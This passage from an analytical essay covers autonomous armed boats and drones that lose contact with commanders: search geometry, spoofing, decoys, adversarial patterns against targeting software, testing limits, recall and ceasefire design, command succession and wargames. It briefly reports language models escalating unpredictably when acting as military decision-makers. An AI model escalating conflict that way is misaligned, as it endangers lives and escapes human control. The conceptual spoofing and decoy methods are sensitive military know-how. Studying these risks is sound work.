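A narrow search is possible only if the commander knows roughly where the target is. If a vessel can move at speed v in any direction, then after time t it may be anywhere in a circle of area:

A = π(vt)²

At 20 km/h, the area is 1,257 km² after a one-hour delay and nine times as large, 11,310 km², after a three-hour delay.

A drone that flies at 100 km/h and sees 5 kilometres to either side searches 1,000 km² an hour. If it starts an hour after the last report, the area where the target could be is already growing by about 2,500 km² an hour, so the drone can never search all of it.

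As the area grows, so does the number of other vessels the drone might mistake for its target. Suppose there is one other vessel for every 100 km², and the software has the same 95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false-alarm rates as before. If a drone or group of drones could examine the whole area, the results would be:

| Time since last report | Possible area | Other vessels | Share of alarms that are real |
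|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 314 km² | 3 | 97% |
| 1 hour | 1,257 km² | 13 | 88% |
| 3 hours | 11,310 km² | 113 | 46% |
| 6 hours | 45,239 km² | 452 | 17% |

The software is equally good in every row, but the same alarm becomes much weaker evidence as the last report gets older. A weapon could allow for this by requiring a closer match as time passes, or by aborting after a set time.

The circle is a worst case. Coasts, shallow water and shipping lanes rule out some of it, and a vessel on a regular route may be easy to predict. If the commander is sure the vessel will keep within 15 degrees of its last heading, the possible area shrinks to a twelfth of the circle. But a captain who knows someone is looking for the vessel has good reason to turn.

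### False signals, decoys and compromised software

The errors described so far could happen without deception. An opponent can cause more by timing its jamming to exploit a weapon's rules for regaining permissions, and in other ways.

A false satellite-navigation signal that leads one munition out of its permitted area can do the same to a whole group. If it shifts several drones by 5 kilometres, half the area they search lies outside a permitted box 10 kilometres wide. Comparing their positions will not reveal the error unless at least one drone uses another source, such as a camera view of the coast. Satellite signals also supply the time, so if a spoofer sets a boat's clock back, the boat may accept an expired order as valid.

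Decoys work against both people and software. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drone operators reported the copies as real. Decoys can also undo the benefit of a narrow search. In the area with 10 targets among 100 objects, adding 30 decoys that trigger alarms as often as real targets do would cut the share of alarms triggered by real targets from 91 to 24 per cent.

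Researchers have made image-recognition software misread road signs by putting stickers on them. An opponent who captures a drone could test paint patterns against its software until one hides a vehicle or makes a bus look like a truck. The pattern may then work against every drone with the same software until the drones' owners discover it and send a correction, which cannot reach the drones while they are out of contact.

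Attacks on a network's software may be harder to notice than jamming. *Conceptualization and cases of study on cyber operations* (Sotelo Monge and Maestre Vidal, 2021) describes how an attacker could make computers at the tactical edge run unnecessary programs. The number of requests looks normal, but the extra work drains batteries and weakens the services that give units their shared picture. The extra heat could also help an enemy find a hidden unit. The scenarios are fictional, so they illustrate how such an attack might work but can't be used to estimate how often one would succeed.

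The US Army found more ordinary weaknesses in its prototype Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system, which connects commanders, soldiers and weapons. The defence company Anduril was building it under a $100 million contract, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. In a memo of 5 September 2025, the Army official Gabriele Chiulli warned that an opponent was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access", according to Mike Stone's Reuters article *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (2025). Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk". Stone also quotes a complaint that the Army could not control "who sees what" or see what users were doing.

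The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process that helped in "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities", Reuters reports. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir denied that anyone had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The Army has since expanded the system and tested it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes the system as "ready to scale".

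Security reviews are meant to find such flaws in prototypes, and these accounts do not report an actual intrusion. But according to Anduril, soldiers had already used the system to fire 26 live artillery missions in an exercise. If an intruder changed a target list in a system like this, uncrewed boats could load the false list before leaving port. Without a record of what users had done, the Army might not discover the change until the boats were out of contact.

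Kott and colleagues suggest physically separating a machine's weapons from its learning software and having conventional software or a person control the weapons. This separation, like Oktenli's separate mechanism for permissions, gives little protection if both parts rely on the same corrupted list.

### What testing can establish

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Operational tests examine how well troops can use a system in realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, during development, and addresses the challenges of removing human operators or greatly reducing their role. The Pentagon's development-test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled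 Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

Tests work well for checking whether a system responds to a specified fault as it should. Engineers can cut a link and see whether a gun stops firing, or deliver a cancellation before the order it cancels and see whether a boat still attacks. They can also leave a computer running for as long as the longest planned mission, which would have exposed the timing error at Dhahran. The 2025 boat accidents off California reportedly involved faults between onboard systems, so engineers need to test the connections between those systems as well as the radio.

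Combinations of faults are harder to test thoroughly than single faults. Suppose a boat relies on a radio link, satellite navigation, a camera, a radar and a clock, and each can be good, degraded, missing or false. That gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Testing each one ten times would take 10,240 runs, before varying the weather, the target or the order in which the faults occur. Simulation can provide many of these runs, but only for faults that its designers thought to include.

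An opponent who adapts creates a different problem. If the software fails in one situation in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 randomly chosen tests will all miss the failure. Even if testers measure the failure rate correctly, an enemy who discovers the situation can create it every time. The measured rate applies only to conditions like those in the test, and an opponent is trying to produce different ones. Testers can ask a separate team to look for weaknesses, but some may still exist even if that team finds none.

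Testing can also find a problem that then goes uncorrected, as happened with Patriot. Hawley reports that operational tests before 2003 had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. After the war, it tested new software intended to fix many of the problems. In that test, Patriot still made friendly-fire errors, dropped tracks and lost network connections too often. The crews were also poorly trained, which made it harder to judge how much the new software helped.

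The corresponding assumption for a machine that will operate alone is that someone will be in contact to catch its mistakes. A useful test would remove that person and count the mistakes the machine makes before anyone outside could know about them.

### When the distant operator is wrong too

Proponents of autonomy can fairly object that this compares a fallible machine with an ideal supervisor. Real supervisors get tired, trust the wrong information and hesitate. They can perform worse with a poor link than with no link, because they may believe they are seeing the current situation.

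On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. One missile hit an aircraft after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed within about two aircraft lengths of its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also been faulty. The cruiser's crew nevertheless believed that both systems were working properly and that all friendly aircraft had landed.

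After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the responsible watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Contact made it possible to correct the error but did not ensure that anyone would act.

The links were only part of the problem. The Navy, in a summary reprinted by SeaWaves, blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and crew members who did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough. More capable software might have detected that the aircraft's speed and path did not match a missile's, but given the same faulty data, it might have repeated the crew's error.

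In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived, as Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. US Central Command had not established the cause when it announced the losses, so the incident is not yet evidence for or against either people or automation.

The Gettysburg case is a strong argument against treating human approval as proof that a target is genuine, but a weaker one for letting a machine decide alone. The crew's worst mistake was to trust information without knowing how good it was, and software can do that too. Operators would be less likely to make this mistake if their screens showed the age of each position and whether the IFF was working. An operator who sees an old position or a failed IFF can refuse to approve an attack, even without knowing what the approaching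 object is.

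## Recall, escalation and the chain of command

Governments with nuclear weapons have long had to plan for losing contact with the people who hold them. The political scientist Peter Feaver described their problem as the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without such an order. A lock that opens only with a code from the president helps to prevent their use without an order. But if an attack destroys the president's communications, the lock may leave the weapons unusable.

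One solution is pre-delegation, in which a leader authorises subordinates to use weapons under conditions set beforehand. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) traces the US version to instructions President Eisenhower authorised in 1957. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at times between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. A commander who may have to act after losing contact must have everything needed to issue a launch order, and could therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine. Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation favours ensuring that weapons can always be used when needed, at the expense of civilian control and of ensuring that they are never used without authorisation.

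### What carries over to conventional machines

An uncrewed boat that can fire after losing contact cannot have a lock that needs a new code from headquarters, so the same trade-off applies. But a nuclear force that fails to respond may leave a country defenceless, while a boat that fails to fire usually misses an opportunity or, at worst, is lost along with the ships it protects. Commanders can therefore favour "never" for most conventional weapons.

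The more armed machines a force has, the harder it is to ensure that none ever makes an unauthorised attack. Suppose each of 1,000 armed boats has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of making such an attack. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one unauthorised attack is 9.5 per cent in a month and 70 per cent in a year.

Nuclear pre-delegation also depends on the commander's integrity. Feaver and Geers worry about officers who feel they must use their weapons or lose them. Software doesn't feel this pressure, but a designer could create the same problem by programming a boat to fire its missiles before it sinks.

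The case for pre-delegation is arguably stronger for defensive nuclear weapons, which had to be used quickly and would mostly have exploded over the United States and Canada instead of enemy territory. The same reasoning supports automatic missile defences on ships. Eisenhower was still uneasy about delegating the use of defensive nuclear weapons that threatened allied territory.

### Submarine B-59

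On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. The captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed their hulls, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington. The US Navy planned to drop four or five harmless explosive charges as a signal for submerged submarines to surface. The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it.

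On 27 October, US ships and aircraft forced one of the submarines, B-59, to the surface. Three Soviet officers left different accounts of what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did.

| Officer | Where he was | His account |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of the radio intercept team | Aboard, but not on the conning tower | Under water and unable to reach the General Staff, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. He consulted two officers, then surfaced. |
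| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not aboard | After surfacing, Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered a dive and the torpedo prepared. A signals officer blocked his way down. Vasily Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. |
| Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff | On the conning tower | After surfacing, searchlights and gunfire from aircraft shocked Savitsky, who could have dived and assumed that war had begun. Within minutes it was clear that the aircraft were firing past the submarine. |

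Orlov's account comes from the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, and Ketov's and Arkhipov's come from the National Security Archive (2022). Orlov says Savitsky ordered the officer in charge of the torpedo to ready it, but Ketov says the order never reached that officer. Arkhipov, the only one of the three on the conning tower, mentioned neither such an order nor his own part in calming Savitsky. He was angry that the story had come out.

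Two more of B-59's officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov, later gave accounts. The Archive cites them as confirming that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo. Peace News reads them as agreeing with Orlov that Savitsky gave the torpedo order before the submarine surfaced. Peace News also states that he needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 omitted the incident, and the first public account did not appear until 1995.

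According to Ketov, Arkhipov realised that what looked like an attack was an attempt to communicate. In Orlov's account, other officers helped an exhausted captain to reconsider. A program can wait, or check whether the hull is intact. But it can allow for the possibility that no war has started only if its designers have given it a way to do so, and other officers cannot persuade it to change a decision.

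The crew's condition also contributed to the danger. Orlov recalled temperatures of 45 to 50°C, men fainting from bad air and a furious captain. A program that followed the oral instructions literally would have held fire because the hull was intact, but one that treated nearby explosions as an attack might have fired.

The peaceful outcome does not show that people are reliable in such conditions. Even if the chance of a launch was 50 per cent, peace was as likely as not, so a single case cannot distinguish well between that and a 10 per cent chance.

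### A ceasefire that does not arrive

The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, almost 29 years after Japan surrendered. He had seen leaflets announcing the surrender but thought they were a trick. He stopped only when his former commander came to the island and relieved him of duty. A machine that accepts only authenticated orders could also keep fighting after a war ends if its keys have expired or the headquarters that held them no longer exists.

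Headquarters can recall silent boats by one-way broadcast, but it cannot tell which boats have received the order. Suppose a ceasefire begins while 40 boats are at sea, and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the recall within a day. The chance that all 40 receive it in that time is only 13 per cent. Repeating the broadcast for three days raises the chance that every boat receives it at least once to 99.5 per cent if each day's failures are unrelated, but a boat with a broken receiver will miss every broadcast.

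A safer method is to let permission to attack expire. If it lasts 24 hours unless headquarters renews it, both governments can set the ceasefire to begin 24 hours after the last renewal. No boat then needs to receive a recall, provided its clock is right. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines similarly requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. However, an enemy can make the permission expire early by jamming the renewals.

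CNAS (2021) warns that handing military operations to machines could make a war harder to end, because combat might move too fast for people to control. A slow machine that has lost contact can also make a war harder to end, because one attack after a ceasefire may persuade the other side that the agreement was a trick.

### Local attacks with political consequences

A machine can stay within its orders and still cause effects that its commander did not intend. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), by Burgess Laird of the US research institute RAND, describes a hypothetical war in the Baltic region around 2030. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force. Russia also relies on such air defences and command posts to protect and control its nuclear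 weapons, so its leaders might think NATO was trying to disarm them, and might use those weapons while they still could.

Air-defence radars are among the safer targets to delegate in terms of harm to civilians, but this example shows that they may be among the more dangerous politically. Planners can exclude particular radars before launch, but nobody can exclude another one if a crisis makes it politically sensitive after contact is lost.

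The side under attack also has to work out whether anyone ordered the attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles into the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said it was a mistake. The United States accepted this, but it was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran–Iraq War. A government might be less willing to believe an enemy that blamed an attack on software.

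Whether or not a government had ordered an attack by one of its machines, it would claim that the machine had malfunctioned. A government that had not ordered the attack could support its claim by recalling similar machines, sharing their settings or paying compensation. But it cannot easily recall machines that are out of contact, and the record of what happened may be aboard the machine that attacked. The government may not know for days whether its own machine was responsible.

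### When machines react to each other

In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology book on Amazon above $23 million. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its own about 27 per cent above the first's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they kept raising the price until a person noticed.

Military software could produce a similar spiral. Suppose two countries each have two boats in a strait, and each country's software is programmed to keep one more boat there than the other country has. If the countries take turns sending reinforcements, with one turn every ten minutes, there are 15 boats in the strait after an hour. A limit on the number of boats would stop this, as would a commander willing to be outnumbered. But neither country's commanders can step in if they have lost contact with their boats.

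Laird describes other ways machines could make a crisis worse. A country that fears a sudden attack by fast machines may strike first. Combat may move too fast for leaders to negotiate. And if one side eases its attacks to show restraint, the other's machines may treat the lull as an opportunity to advance. The first two problems arise from speed and would exist even with perfect communications. The third is worse when leaders lose contact with their machines, because leaders who recognise the gesture cannot tell the machines to respond to it.

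### RAND's wargame

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) at RAND used a wargame to explore these questions in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and US allies had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. Players could change how autonomously their systems operated. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the sequence of events:

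1. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. The carrier was old-fashioned enough that this had little effect.
2. US and Japanese ships exercised near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences in fully autonomous mode. China only watched.
3. On its AI's advice, China blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer. The US players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
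4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the US and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

Wong and colleagues found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. They also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that players in their wargame used more autonomous settings to show resolve. Using autonomy this way adds to the doubt about who ordered an attack. If a government gives its weapons more autonomy as a threat, it will find it harder to call a resulting attack an accident.

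The Sasakawa article also reports RAND's view that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces at risk are machines. The US and Japanese side was closer to this arrangement, while China relied more on AI for decisions and had more people at risk. But the US and Japanese side, which was more cautious, also lost the initiative.

The game provides limited evidence. Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory, and the Sasakawa article notes that results depend on who plays. Without a matching game in which the forces had no autonomous systems, the effect of the machines is hard to separate from the players' choices. Several important steps in the Sasakawa account, such as sinking the submarine, look more like choices to retaliate than machines reacting too fast to stop. The only broken link in that account, to the Chinese carrier, made little difference.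 The game therefore provides more evidence about how opponents misunderstand each other's machines than about machines that nobody can recall.

### Later evidence

Several later games have covered parts of the same problem.

| Game | Set-up | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS and the Hoover Institution, 2024 | Experts played a South China Sea crisis in 2030, with many uncrewed systems on both sides | The United States should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China does not |
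| *Human vs. Machine*, 2024 | 107 national security experts and language models responded to a US–China crisis | Broad agreement, but significant differences in particular actions |
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five language models made military and diplomatic decisions | All showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict |
| Aquatic Tiger, 2026 | Three teams spent two days on long-range underwater drones in a Taiwan conflict | Useful in large numbers and with advance planning, but not decisive |

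The CNAS result reported by Breaking Defense is the most practical, because a country can program its boats to keep their distance without waiting for a treaty. This reduces the number of encounters that could go wrong while the boats are out of contact. Breaking Defense also notes that remote control limits what operators can perceive even when the link works.

In the crisis scenario of *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a new weapon in automatic mode misfired and killed Chinese personnel, so the experiment examined how people and models respond to such an accident, not how often one would occur. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as national decision-makers, which is a very different job from steering a boat or identifying a ship.

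The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) is more relevant to lost contact, because the underwater drones' communications are too limited for commanders to give them new tasks quickly. Much of their usefulness therefore depends on plans made before a conflict. In the game, they showed promise for surveillance, clearing mines and attacks in narrow waters, but were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait.

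Researchers disagree about whether uncrewed systems make escalation more likely. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, contrasts the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's findings with a report from the research organisation CNA, which expects automated systems to be escalatory. CNA's argument is largely conceptual, while Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that leaders retaliate less strongly for a lost drone than for a lost crew. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a US Global Hawk drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate. But if uncrewed craft are safer to attack, opponents may attack them more often, as the players representing China did in the RAND game.

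Better-designed wargames could settle some of this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that the organisers ran as a randomised trial, which makes it easier to separate the effect of AI from that of the players. Most wargames lack such controls. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, they also usually involve few runs and encourage players to act more than they would in reality.

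### When the controlling ship is lost

If an enemy sinks a destroyer that controls six uncrewed boats, another commander has to take over the boats. Shephard Media raised the question of who would take over after the US Navy sent an uncrewed vessel with a carrier group in 2026. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, had told listeners to "imagine having more guns out there". Knowing who controls the boats becomes more important as they carry more weapons.

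Nuclear planners considered a similar problem. If the president died, command could pass down a list of officials, but Feaver and Geers warn that communications might return and fail again as a crisis developed. Several people could then each believe they were president. Feaver and Geers prefer pre-delegation partly because the president keeps legal authority and can resume control when contact returns.

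The boats could end up with two commanders. Suppose the destroyer falls silent at 10:00 to hide, and the plan gives control to a frigate at 12:00. At 12:30 the destroyer orders the boats north while the frigate orders them south. One remedy is to number each change of command. The frigate's orders carry the number 2 and the destroyer's still carry 1, so the boats obey the frigate until it hands control back.

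This works only for boats that have heard about the change. If three of the boats can reach only the destroyer, they will keep obeying it. The destroyer's authority could expire at 12:00 unless the boats have received a renewal from the fleet commander. But if neither the renewal nor the frigate's first order arrives, the boats will have no commander.

The new commander also needs the boats' secret keys, their current orders and a record of what they have already attacked. Sharing these with every ship in the group makes it easier for a new commander to take over, but an enemy who captures one ship may then be able to command all the boats. Planners could reduce this risk by giving two or three ships the power to order attacks and the rest only the power to recall the boats or stop an attack.

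### Who answers for the result

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) propose dividing responsibility among three groups. Designers would write the basic logic, commanders would set the mission and its limits, and supervisors in the field would stay in real-time contact and be able to stop the system. People would also have to approve every attack, and a continuous record would let investigators examine each decision.

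A machine out of contact has no such supervisor. Under this proposal, it could navigate or gather information but could not attack without new approval. This would make clear who is responsible for an attack, but it would rule out the weapons that proponents of autonomy most want for contested communications. It would also prevent an isolated ship from firing at incoming missiles unless the rules made an exception.

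If a force allows such attacks, more of the responsibility has to rest on decisions made before contact is lost. The commander should answer for choosing a busy shipping lane and a six-hour search, any engineer who hid a known fault should answer for hiding it, and the officials who approved the weapon should answer for the evidence they accepted. Investigators can assign responsibility this way only if each decision is recorded ashore with the name of the person who made it, since the boat's own records are lost if it sinks.

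Even a complete record may lead to no punishment, as happened after Patriot missiles shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. Several people had contributed to that error, and autonomous weapons would probably add more contributors, including software suppliers.

### When silence protects good command

A working link can also cause problems by letting a commander overrule a subordinate who has a better view of the battle. At the Battle of Copenhagen in 1801, Admiral Hyde Parker signalled to Horatio Nelson to break off the attack. Nelson, who was several kilometres closer to the Danish line and could see the fighting better, ignored the signal and won. Some historians think Parker meant the signal only as permission to withdraw.

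A good link can tempt political leaders, as well as generals, to direct subordinates. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that political leaders could direct small units from the capital, bypassing the headquarters in between and the advice of their own staffs. Feaver and Geers quote Dave Deptula, a retired US general, who thought the cure for micromanagement was to give "the people who are closest to the problem" the authority to attack.

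This is a good argument for letting a ship's captain ignore or delay some messages from headquarters, and perhaps for occasional radio silence, but a weak one for isolating a machine. Silence helped Nelson because he could judge the battle for himself, and a boat with a fixed list of targets is much less able to do that.

Distant leaders can control machines too closely even when communications are cut, because they can write detailed permissions into a boat's software before it sails. The boat will follow them more exactly than any captain would. A local commander who sees that the permissions no longer fit the situation may be unable to change them. To protect local command, headquarters has to let nearby officers adjust a machine's instructions, at least to make them more restrictive.

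### US Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is planning a new organisation to bring together its scattered drone programmes. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced US Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and a team called Project Agincourt is setting it up under Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November from West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, with these dates:

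| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on powers over purchasing and other powers like those of a military service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A four-star officer would lead the command. According to Vincent, creating a unified combatant command of this kind requires legislation, which Congress had not passed by early December. If Congress does not act, the memo allows Hegseth to "delegate available authorities as necessary". He could use this to start parts of the work, but he can delegate only powers he already has.

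The memo's mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and to integrate industry with the armed forces. Robotics careers could produce operators who understand lost-link behaviour, and a single organisation could set common formats for recall messages, command numbers and mission records. Both would help with succession and accountability, especially when one service's ship has to take over another's boats. Neither the mission nor the published deadlines include any of these formats.

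The command would do less to prevent escalation. A common recall message would still have to reach the boat, and a better purchasing system would not help an opponent judge whether an attack was deliberate. If the command fields many more machines before anyone has agreed how to recall them, it could make an unauthorised attack more likely.

Autonomous Warfare Command could also make it unclear whose instructions a boat should follow. A boat in the Pacific might get its software settings from that command, its mission from the regional commander and its daily orders from a destroyer. If these conflict after the boat loses contact, it needs a rule about which to follow, and one of those commanders has to approve that rule before the boat sails.
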